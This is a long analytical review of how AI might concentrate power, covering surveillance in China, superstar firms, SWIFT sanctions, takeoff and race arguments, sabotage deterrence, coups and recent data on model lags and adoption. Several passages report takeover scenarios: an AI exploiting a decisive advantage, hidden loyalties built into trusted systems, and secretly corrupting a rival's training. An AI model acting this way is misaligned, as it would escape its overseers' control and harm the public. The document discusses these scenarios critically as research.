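Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that unrest led local governments in China to buy more facial recognition software, and that places that had bought more then had less unrest. The study combined 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. To separate the software's effect from other differences between places, the researchers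 looked at kinds of weather that bring people onto the streets, which had less effect where the police had more of the technology. The firms that won contracts also became more innovative, so repression and the industry supported each other.

The count of unrest comes from news reports. If officials who buy cameras also silence reporters, some of the missing protests may have happened but gone unreported. We also don't know how much the software would have achieved without the extra cameras that local governments bought with it.

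Later work suggests the effect on ordinary people may wear off. In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) find that monitoring makes people in China more compliant, partly because they watch themselves and each other, but that this effect fades as they get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk. In November 2022, crowds in Beijing, Shanghai and other cities protested against the country's strict COVID rules despite the cameras. The government dropped most of the rules within weeks. Police used phone data to trace people who had been at the protests.

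By 2022, computers had reduced, but not eliminated, a ruler's need for people to carry out surveillance. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, one for every 180 residents, and an even larger number of informers. China could watch far more people with each officer, but in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe a system that combines digital technology with grassroots organisations. In Xinjiang, where the state detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims from 2017, the regional government advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in about a year.

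### Superstar firms

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), by David Autor and four other economists, used American census data from 1982 to 2012 and found that sales had shifted to the biggest companies. In the average retail industry, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from about 15% to 30%, and in manufacturing it rose from 38% to 43%. This happened even though the personal computer had seemed likely to give small firms the same tools as large ones.

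Workers' share of income fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. This could happen without any firm cutting wages. Suppose two firms have equal income, and one pays 70% of it in wages and the other 50%, for an average of 60%. If the second firm grows to 80% of their combined income, the average falls to 54%. Autor and colleagues found that most of the decline came from this kind of shift toward firms that pay out a smaller share in wages.

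"The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms" argues that technology and global markets increasingly reward the most productive company in each industry. Consistent with that, the economist James Bessen found more concentration in industries that invested heavily in their own software. Thomas Philippon instead blames weak antitrust enforcement, pointing out that concentration rose less in Europe, where firms used the same computers. National figures can also mislead. When a large grocery chain opens a shop in a town with one grocer, the chain's national share rises, but the town gains a competitor.

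Political power over what people can read or say depends less on sales than on control of a bottleneck, such as a social network or an app store. In January 2021, after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts while he was still in office. But governments can also put pressure on the companies that control these bottlenecks. That September, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after Russian officials threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia.

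### Hubs that a state can use

Networks that were supposed to have no centre often developed one, because a hub saves effort. Connecting 11,000 banks directly to one another takes about 60 million lines, while connecting them all to one hub takes 11,000. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, is such a hub.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut an opponent off (the "chokepoint effect"). Britain had done both with its telegraph cables. After the September 2001 attacks, the American government secretly obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European law and American pressure. This and an oil embargo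 helped cut Iran's oil exports by about half, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme.

That is a clearer case of successful compellence than most nuclear threats. It also shows that an open network can distribute power unevenly between states. When the United States abandoned the Iran agreement in 2018, European governments wanted to keep trading, but SWIFT cut off Iranian banks again, even though it is based in Europe.

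After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments removed several of its largest banks from SWIFT and froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. But Russia kept fighting, and its economy shrank by only a few per cent that year, partly because Europe kept buying its gas. Russia had set up its own payment messaging system in 2014, when Western governments first discussed cutting it off from SWIFT, and China had opened a system for payments in yuan in 2015. Neither came close to replacing SWIFT, but each threat to cut a country off gave other countries a reason to build alternatives.

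## How the past has been used to argue about AI, 2014 to 2026

Russia and China had years to start building alternatives to SWIFT, but in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a technology that might improve too quickly for rivals to respond. Once a project had an AI system about as good at research as its own staff, that system could help design a better one, which could help design a better one still. Bostrom called the transition from roughly human ability to far greater ability a takeoff, and thought it might take decades or only days.

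### Bostrom on historical lags

Bostrom argued that the leading project's chance of a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the project's lead over its nearest competitor. To estimate that lead, he looked at earlier races. China kept the secret of making silk for more than two thousand years, but leads in modern races have been much shorter. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union. Bostrom expected serious competitors in AI to be a few months to a few years apart.

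Bostrom thought that a fast takeoff would probably leave one AI project dominant and that a slow one probably would not, because rival projects are more likely to go through a slow takeoff at the same time. If two projects are six months apart and a takeoff lasts two months, the leader finishes four months before its rival begins. If it lasts ten years, the two overlap for nine and a half years, with one slightly ahead.

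He also asked whether the winner would use its advantage. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States could have tried to build up its arsenal and threaten every other nuclear programme, or traded its bombs for a strong world government, but it did neither. Bostrom thought an AI system might hesitate less. Governments are unsure of success, divided internally and worried about harm to people, while an AI system pursuing a simple goal might have none of these problems.

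The historical lags are fairly well established, but no earlier technology has gone through a takeoff of this kind, so we cannot learn from history how long one would last. The atomic bomb also shows that a four-year lead may be worth little if the leader needs those years to build factories. Kokotajlo, however, argued in his work on the conquistadors that an AI system might take over with a much smaller advantage than Bostrom had in mind.

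### Garfinkel and the future of democracy

Garfinkel's history of general-purpose technologies leads him to expect slow, staggered change. Electricity, for example, reached the telegraph in the 1840s, street lamps and trams in the 1880s, and most factory machines only in the 1920s. No country could have pulled ahead in all these uses in a single year.

Garfinkel makes an exception for AI that could do nearly all the work people do. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others that machines could not do, so the number of workers still limited what an economy could produce. If machines could replace workers in general, an economy could grow by building more machines. He thinks such AI might deserve comparison with the farming or industrial revolution as a whole, not just with electricity.

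In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), Garfinkel applied this to politics. States have existed for about five thousand years, and mass democracy for perhaps 150, or 3% of that time. Democracy spread alongside industry, which gave employers a reason to educate workers and gave workers ways to organise. If it depends on those conditions, it may disappear when they do. He offered this as a reason to worry, not as a settled forecast.

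A medieval king needed his peasants' labour about as much as a factory owner needed mill hands, yet few peasants had any say in government. The long record of undemocratic states therefore shows that rulers' dependence on people is not enough to produce democracy. Whether an established democracy would collapse without that dependence remains untested, because no rich democracy has yet stopped needing its workers.

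*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from Garfinkel's exception. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the paper estimates that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. The paper argues that once AI does as much research as people do, a century of technological progress could happen in ten years.

To show what that would be like, the paper replays the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times their real speed. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first bomb test. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one they reached.

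If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner, but people and institutions would not speed up. The paper compares this to living through the century at its normal pace but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The comparison explains well why speed would be dangerous, but much less about who would gain. The tenfold speed is an assumption of the replay, and the paper accepts that fields with slow or expensive experiments would advance less. Nuclear weapons development was one such field, since most of the Manhattan Project's money went on building plants.

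### Aschenbrenner's new Manhattan Project

In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he called it plausible that AI would do the work of AI researchers by 2027. He thought these systems might then make ten years' progress in a year or less. He argued that no private company could protect something so valuable from Chinese spies, so he expected the American government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, in an effort resembling the Manhattan Project.

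Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to estimate how much military advantage a lead in AI would give. The American-led coalition had weapons perhaps two or three decades more advanced than Iraq's, and it won with very few losses. He argued that if AI compresses decades of research into a year or so, a lead of one to three years might be equally decisive.

Aschenbrenner drew his lesson about secrecy from the early history of the bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists tested impure graphite, wrongly concluded that graphite would not work, and relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway. Aschenbrenner thinks that withholding this one result may have led Germany to pursue the wrong approach, and that AI companies in 2024 were giving away discoveries of similar value.

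Historians and researchers who have studied Szilard are more cautious. According to Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Katja Grace concluded in 2015 that his campaign for secrecy had limited or ambiguous success. Germany spent far less on a bomb than the United States did, so it would probably have failed even with good graphite. The Soviet Union, which did make a serious effort, got the American design from spies. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can worsen a government's decisions by shutting out people who would have noticed its mistakes.

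The Gulf War is an even weaker guide. According to Biddle, Iraqi mistakes multiplied the effect of American technology, so the same lead might achieve far less against a competent army. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, whereas China has hundreds. A country trying to dominate China would have to be confident of stopping nearly all of them. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make this possible by finding submarines and intercepting missiles. He may be right, but he cannot support the claim with history, because no government has ever tried to disarm a nuclear rival.

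### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that China would let such a project finish. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. In it, they argue that a state facing permanent domination would sabotage its rival's project first. The state might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the AI system's training, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

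The comparison with the Cold War is loose. Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires it to attack before its rival succeeds, based on an estimate of how close the rival is.

Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units if a rival reaches superintelligence first, and 10 for each project it sabotages. It should attack any project that it thinks has more than a 10% chance of success. If it sees twenty large projects and expects one to succeed, it gives each a 5% chance and attacks none, and the rival wins. If a scare raises its estimate to 15% each, it attacks all twenty, even though about seventeen are harmless by its own estimate. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend more openness between governments partly to prevent such errors.

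Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent for sabotaging AI projects than mutual destruction is, and most of them delayed the programme without ending it. Norwegian commandos wrecked Germany's heavy-water equipment in February 1943, but the Germans had it running again within months, and American bombers attacked the plant that November. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded a secret programme. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. A government that relied on sabotage to stop superintelligence would probably have to repeat it for years, risking war each time.

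American policy in the late 1940s also fits MAIM poorly. The United States left the Soviet nuclear programme alone, partly because it could not find the plants. Data centres are much easier to find, but satellite photographs cannot show what they are computing.

### The wider nuclear comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Some concern the early years of the bomb, and others military strategy, international agreements or the safety of power stations. Many adapt a particular nuclear institution for AI.

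| Nuclear model | Proposal for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants | An international agency that inspects AI projects | Software is harder to monitor than uranium, and the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules |
| Control of uranium and plutonium | Control of advanced chips | Chips are not radioactive, and anyone can copy a trained model once it is public |
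| Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American offer to share civilian nuclear technology | "Chips for Peace", which shares benefits with countries that regulate AI and restricts supplies to others | Countries outside the group may see it as a way to keep them behind |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A treaty that lets advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with rules for its use and shared benefits | The superpowers agreed to the original only once each could badly hurt the other |

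Other critics reject the whole comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Besides the differences in physical form, ownership and range of uses, they point out that AI progress is fast and hard to predict, and that governments do not agree on its danger as they did on that of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. According to Hatz, most scholars also reject the term "arms race" for AI competition in general, though some apply it to military uses.

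Some works in the review answer these objections by changing the comparison. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues built a model that combines a nuclear arms race with a patent race, in which competitors don't know how far away success is. In their model, spending on safety can increase total risk, because a competitor that feels safer releases a less mature system sooner. The danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched. Mauricio Baker argued from the history of arms control that inspectors could verify limits on AI about as well as limits on missiles, if governments focus on chips and start developing the methods early. Jeffrey Ding found that American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety depended heavily on trust, because explaining a complicated safety device can reveal how the weapon works.

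Hatz concludes that the nuclear comparison is useful even where it does not fit. It provides a vocabulary for discussing strategy and examples of failed plans to avoid, such as the Baruch Plan. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously. This conclusion is reasonable, but the choice of works favours it. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to recommend something about AI, so most of their authors had already decided that the comparison was worth making. If the comparison is mainly valuable for stimulating ideas, it offers little support for a prediction about who will hold power.

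Readers can also draw opposite lessons from the four years of the American nuclear monopoly. Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, observes that atomic bombs were used in war only while the United States had a monopoly, and that restraint took hold after other countries had them. He suggests that the same may be true of AI, and that the United States need not race ahead even if China refuses an agreement. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, considers an American lead the safest outcome. The evidence for Basu's view is weaker than it sounds, because the United States dropped both bombs in the last days of a world war and then used none in the remaining four years of its monopoly.

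### Rulers who no longer need people

The nuclear comparison is mostly about power between states. Since 2025 several writers have argued that the greater danger is within states, because AI could end rulers' dependence on people. Dean Ball makes this argument briefly in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), the first post on the blog of a research team he leads at OpenAI, though he says the views are his own. He writes that autonomous machines might soon replace soldiers and police, AI might run government offices, and data centres might provide the revenue that now comes from taxpayers. A government would then not need to bargain with its citizens.

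*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone planning it. Companies serve consumers because consumers earn wages to spend, and governments listen to citizens partly because citizens work, pay taxes and fight. Suppose a company replaces its managers with AI and becomes faster and cheaper. Its competitors have to follow, and so does any government that wants to keep up with its neighbours. Each step may be sensible for the organisation that takes it. But people gradually lose the jobs that gave them influence, and the institutions that might pass laws to protect them need them less each year.

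In *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare governments and companies that depend on income from AI to countries that depend on income from oil. A government that taxes wages gains when its people are healthy and educated. Suppose it collects 80 in wage taxes, and spending 10 on schools would raise that revenue by 20%. The spending brings in 16, which leaves the government 6 better off. If machines have taken so much work that wage taxes bring in only 20, the same spending brings in 4 and leaves the government 6 worse off. Drago and Laine fear that governments and companies that depend on AI would neglect people, as some oil states have done.

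Researchers disagree about how far oil has this effect. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the damage began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil companies and started to collect the profits themselves. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its large oil fields in 1969, and it remains one. If oil is a good guide, AI revenue would be most dangerous where rulers already face few limits. But even Norway still needs most of its people to work, and Drago and Laine expect AI to remove that need.

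A small group might also seize power quickly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three ways AI could make this easier. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves rather than to the law. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people trust. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is especially good at planning a coup, for example by finding weaknesses in a government's computers.

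The Kapp Putsch in Germany shows how such a workforce might help a coup succeed. On 13 March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, declared himself chancellor. Unions called a general strike, civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank refused to pay out money. Kapp gave up after four days. If AI systems that obeyed only Kapp had run the offices, the railways and the bank, the rebels' few thousand soldiers might have been enough to keep him in power.

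The claim that AI ends rulers' dependence on people is weakest while automation is incomplete. If AI does nine tenths of an army's work, the people who do the last tenth may have more leverage than before, like the strikers at Flint. A ruler also depends on whoever builds and maintains the machines. Hitler and Stalin depended on people without granting them political rights, though a ruler with machines would not have to make even the small pay concessions the Nazis made to German workers.

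Dictators have particular reasons to want such machines. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that capable officials and generals are useful to a ruler but could overthrow him, so he often appoints loyal incompetents and governs badly as a result. AI might let him watch his officials more closely or replace them. Gunitsky's example of monitoring is Zero Trust, a Chinese system that compared government databases to catch corrupt officials. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 that it had caught more than 8,000 people but that several local governments had switched it off, as their officials still had the power to do. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, likewise argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression, contrary to the common belief that it solves a dictator's problems.

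Elections might survive all this and mean very little. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines a United States in which AI has made voters rich and they elect whoever promises them the most, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what voters believe. This differs from the history of oil states and coups because the people who lose power are comfortable and may not notice the loss.

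### Colonised societies

Carvalho has compared people facing advanced AI with colonised societies. The comparison is about how people live under a stronger power, while Kokotajlo used the conquistadors to discuss how such a power wins. Some colonial rulers needed the people they ruled more than others did, so colonies offer a rough test of the argument about dependence.

In the early twentieth century, about a thousand senior British officials governed some 300 million people in India. They relied on Indian clerks, police and soldiers, and from 1920 Mohandas Gandhi's movement took advantage of this by asking Indians to stop cooperating. In Tasmania, by contrast, settlers wanted land and had little need for Aboriginal labour. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived on the island in 1803. By the mid-1830s, disease and settlers' violence had killed most of them, and the government had moved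 about 200 survivors to a smaller island.

This contrast suggests that people are in most danger when a stronger group wants their land but not their work. But being needed did not protect people in the Congo. King Leopold II of Belgium needed them to collect rubber, and his agents forced them to do it by taking hostages and burning villages. Millions of people died between 1885 and 1908. Being needed helped people mainly when they could refuse, as was roughly the case for soldiers and factory workers in Europe. The comparison between colonisers and AI is also limited, because colonisers had their own interests, while AI may have none apart from those of the people who control it.

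### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against these predictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They divide technological change into steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use them, and organisations change how they work to get the full benefit. AI research can move very fast without speeding up the later steps, because those depend on habits, laws, training and trust.

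Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the developer's tests, but when researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed about two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations have good reason to adopt AI slowly where mistakes can kill people, and that regulators often require them to. They expect the full economic effects of AI to take decades, as those of electricity did.

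Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. They argue that people dominate other animals because of technology they have built up over thousands of years, not because their brains have improved in that time, and that AI adds to that technology. When machines took over physical work during the Industrial Revolution, people increasingly supervised machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more jobs to consist of instructing and checking AI, which would leave many people with some control over it.

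If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the plans of Aschenbrenner and of Hendrycks and his co-authors could do harm. Keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands would concentrate power, and one leak or one bad leader could undo the arrangement. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to spread AI widely and strengthen the defences of many institutions. Their objection is serious because a government that centralised AI to keep it safe might repeat what the Weimar Republic did with radio.

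Ding's theory of diffusion supports them on the pace of change. It implies that the country that spreads AI most widely will gain most from it, so governments should worry less about a short lead in research. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, adds that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that less drastic remedies are often available.

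The argument from slow adoption has gaps. Ding's theory assumes that people have to spread a technology. If AI systems can do an engineer's work, a shortage of engineers might not hold a country back as it did Russia with electricity. The limits on adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also matter less to some users. A secret police force, unlike a hospital, does not have to answer to courts or to the people it affects. The Manhattan Project went from its first large plants to a working bomb in under three years. Slow adoption can also preserve a lead. Britain stayed ahead for much of the nineteenth century because other countries needed decades to adopt its methods, and it acquired a large part of its empire in the meantime.

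### Manheim on the cost of normal transitions

In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, David Manheim accepts for the sake of argument that AI is a normal technology but denies that this is good news. He points out that farming brought more food but also about ten thousand years of worse health for most people, and that industry brought roughly a century of dangerous work, pollution and disease. The benefits came later, to other people. He suggests that technologies that change production or coordination tend to help the powerful first. His exceptions include vaccines, sanitation and washing machines, because they are directly useful to the person who has them.

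Manheim thinks AI's harmful period may be even shorter. Earlier harmful periods shortened from ten thousand years to one hundred, and the same ratio would make the next one last one year. He admits that there are very few cases, and two are not enough to establish a trend. He gives odds of two to one that, if AI leads to a good future by 2040, people will agree that it clearly did more harm than good for a time.

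He discloses that part of his list came from ChatGPT. When he first asked about each technology's near-term effects, the answers left out the harms. He then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had harmed most of the people it affected, and called this a leading question. Some details are also wrong. He says over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, but inspectors counted only about 420,000 textile factory workers in 1839, when Britain had more than 18 million people.

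These faults do not refute his main point, which the fate of the hand weavers and the slow growth of British wages before 1840 partly support. But even if a transition hurt most people for a generation, that would not show that power had become permanently concentrated. Cholera in factory towns made people's lives worse without giving anyone more control over them, and some of those towns later elected reforming councils that built the sewers.

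### An estimate of 23 per cent

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, so it excludes the risk that AI itself takes over.

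Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that both assumptions hold should put the risk at about 14% (0.6 × 0.23), plus whatever risk remains if they do not. For a reader who considers superintelligence impossible, the estimate gives no information about the future.

nonplus assigns most of this risk to routes in which a country's leader takes part. In the two likeliest, an authoritarian state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or an elected leader teams up with a top AI company. The routes in which only company leaders take power add up to about 8%, because a company's own government could see it growing too strong and stop it.

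nonplus gives wide ranges and says openly that the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model that itself takes gut estimates as inputs. A model of this kind can make reasoning more orderly, but it cannot make the inputs more reliable. Suppose a route to power has three steps and each has a 60% chance of succeeding. The whole route then has a 22% chance. If each step has a 50% chance instead, the figure falls to 12.5%, and at 70% it rises to 34%. Few people could say with confidence which of those guesses is best, so 23% mainly records how worried one careful person is.

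The ranking of the routes may be more useful than the total, because history can test some of the reasoning behind it. The East India Company, the best-known case of a firm that ruled a large territory, began its conquest of Bengal in 1757 and eventually had an army of more than 200,000 men. The British government brought the company under control, as the estimate would lead us to expect, but slowly. Parliament put the company's Indian affairs under a government board in 1784, and the Crown took over its territories only in 1858, after a large part of the company's army had rebelled.

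## What AI has done to power so far, 2022 to 2026

Forecasts of extreme concentration concern AI that nobody has built yet. Today's AI came into wide use only after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Four years is a short time for a technology to shift power between or within states, but it is long enough to measure how quickly rivals copy the leading systems, who owns the computers that run them, and whether employers and governments need fewer people.

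### How far behind the followers are

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each AI model. Its researchers Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards used these scores to compare closed models, which customers can reach only through a company's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They found that the best open model was on average four months behind the leading model from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to outscore the earlier leading model outright. An earlier Epoch study found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap has recently widened a little.

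The real lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and companies with closed models do not always release their best work.

Many of the leading open models are Chinese. Every model to lead the Epoch AI index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. But Stanford University's AI Index report concluded in 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026).

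In Emberson and Edwards's comparison, the best open models scored about 8 points below the leading models, which scored nearly 160. That gap is only about 5%, but open models took about four months to close it. The two sources also disagree on whether a Chinese model has ever led, so the answer depends partly on which tests are used.

A seven-month lead can matter a good deal because AI is improving quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete 80% of the time was doubling about every 4.2 months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about three times as long as those its rival can handle.

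Chinese AI developers advance quickly partly because they are following American companies. They can train a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), adopt techniques that American companies have already shown to work, buy similar training data, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without these advantages they would be 13 to 14 months behind the American companies instead of six or seven. If that is right, an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

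The figure of 13 to 14 months is a rough guess, because nobody can observe how China would do if it didn't follow the United States. American companies and officials are now trying to make copying harder. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation may increase China's lag to nine months.

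Copying gives customers cheaper alternatives. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. Building the site cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. OpenAI's budget model cost $4.35, so low prices are not unique to China. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models. One San Francisco start-up cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by switching, though its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

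### Many developers, few owners

Computing power is much less widely spread than good models. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The calculation leaves out some owners and compares chips by their top speed, which is only a rough guide to their usefulness. A separate Epoch AI note, *Who owns the world's compute?*, reports that Google alone has about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022.

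The companies that own the most chips are not always the ones that build the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from these large owners, according to Epoch AI, and so depend on companies that include some of their competitors. OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

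Even when rivals catch up quickly, there may be only a few large producers, because copying a model takes much less computing power than running it for everyone. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If a Chinese company matched an American model after six months, and each copy of either model needed the same computing power, the United States could still run about 16 copies for every one in China. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1950, when it knew how to make atomic bombs but had far fewer than the United States.

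Money reinforces the difference. A follower avoids paying for the leader's failed experiments, but it still has to buy chips to train each new model and serve its customers. The five large owners spent $412 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, according to TechInformed. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because most of them give their best models away.

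China has more AI developers than the United States. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. This makes it harder for the United States to hold China back by restricting one firm, but all of the Chinese companies share a small supply of chips. The evidence suggests that model development has spread, while computing power is concentrated in a few firms and one country.

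### Adoption compared with electricity

About 22% of American firms used AI by August 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to a Census Bureau survey (Tran 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis). *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna 2026) found that larger firms are more likely to use AI, and that most firms that don't use it say it doesn't apply to their work.

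Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on whether they count firms or the workers those firms employ. According to TechInformed, a Federal Reserve note reported that 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 78% of workers. Suppose an economy has 95 firms with 10 employees each and five firms with 500 each. If all five large firms and 13 small ones use AI, then 18% of firms use it and they employ 76% of workers, though most of those workers may never use it themselves.

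Surveys also ask different questions. A manager might answer no when asked about using AI to produce goods, but yes when asked whether someone in the office uses a chatbot. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that such differences in wording help explain why published figures vary so much.

Electricity seems to have spread more slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and passed half only around 1920. These figures measure electricity's share of factory power, however, while the Census survey counts any firm that uses AI, even for one small task, which is like counting a factory with a single electric lamp in the 1880s as an adopter of electricity.

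Many firms still seem to be at an early stage of using AI. A regional survey by the New York Federal Reserve, reported in Liberty Street Economics (2026), found that firms were adopting AI quickly but generally investing modestly in it, and that a small share of each firm's workers accounted for most of the use. AI is spreading at work about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s, according to national surveys cited in the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*. These findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that organisations will take decades to reorganise around AI, though they made it only in 2025. The surveys can't rule out a faster change later, because the tools firms are adopting today still need people to direct them.

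### Young workers

If employers needed fewer people, workers would lose some of the leverage that helped them win shorter hours and union rights. The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. A 2025 version of the paper put the gap at 16%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

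The 19% is a gap between groups and does not mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. Suppose employment of young people starts at 100 in both more and less exposed work, then rises to 110 in less exposed work. A 19% gap would put employment in exposed work at 89, a fall of 11%, and much of that fall may come from employers hiring fewer newcomers.

Critics objected as soon as the first version appeared, according to Fortune (2026). One difficulty is that the Stanford research institute SIEPR notes other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only on 30 November of that year. Interest rates had started to rise in March, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both changes could have hurt young programmers even without AI, but they explain less convincingly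 why the gap was still widening in 2026.

Other studies find little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and reported in 2025 that chatbots had barely changed pay or hours. Denmark's worker protections differ from those in other countries, and the data ended before the most recent models were released. The St. Louis Fed found that most firms in its region expected little or no change in staffing over the next year and were using AI to produce more with the staff they had. In the New York survey, layoffs were uncommon, and some firms had hired fewer people because of AI while others had hired people to help them use it.

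The payroll evidence deserves weight because of its size and because the gap has kept growing. Even if AI caused the whole gap, employers would still depend on nearly as many people as before. The loss falls on people who have no job yet and so cannot strike. During Engels' pause, by contrast, wages lagged behind output for workers in general.

### AI in AI research

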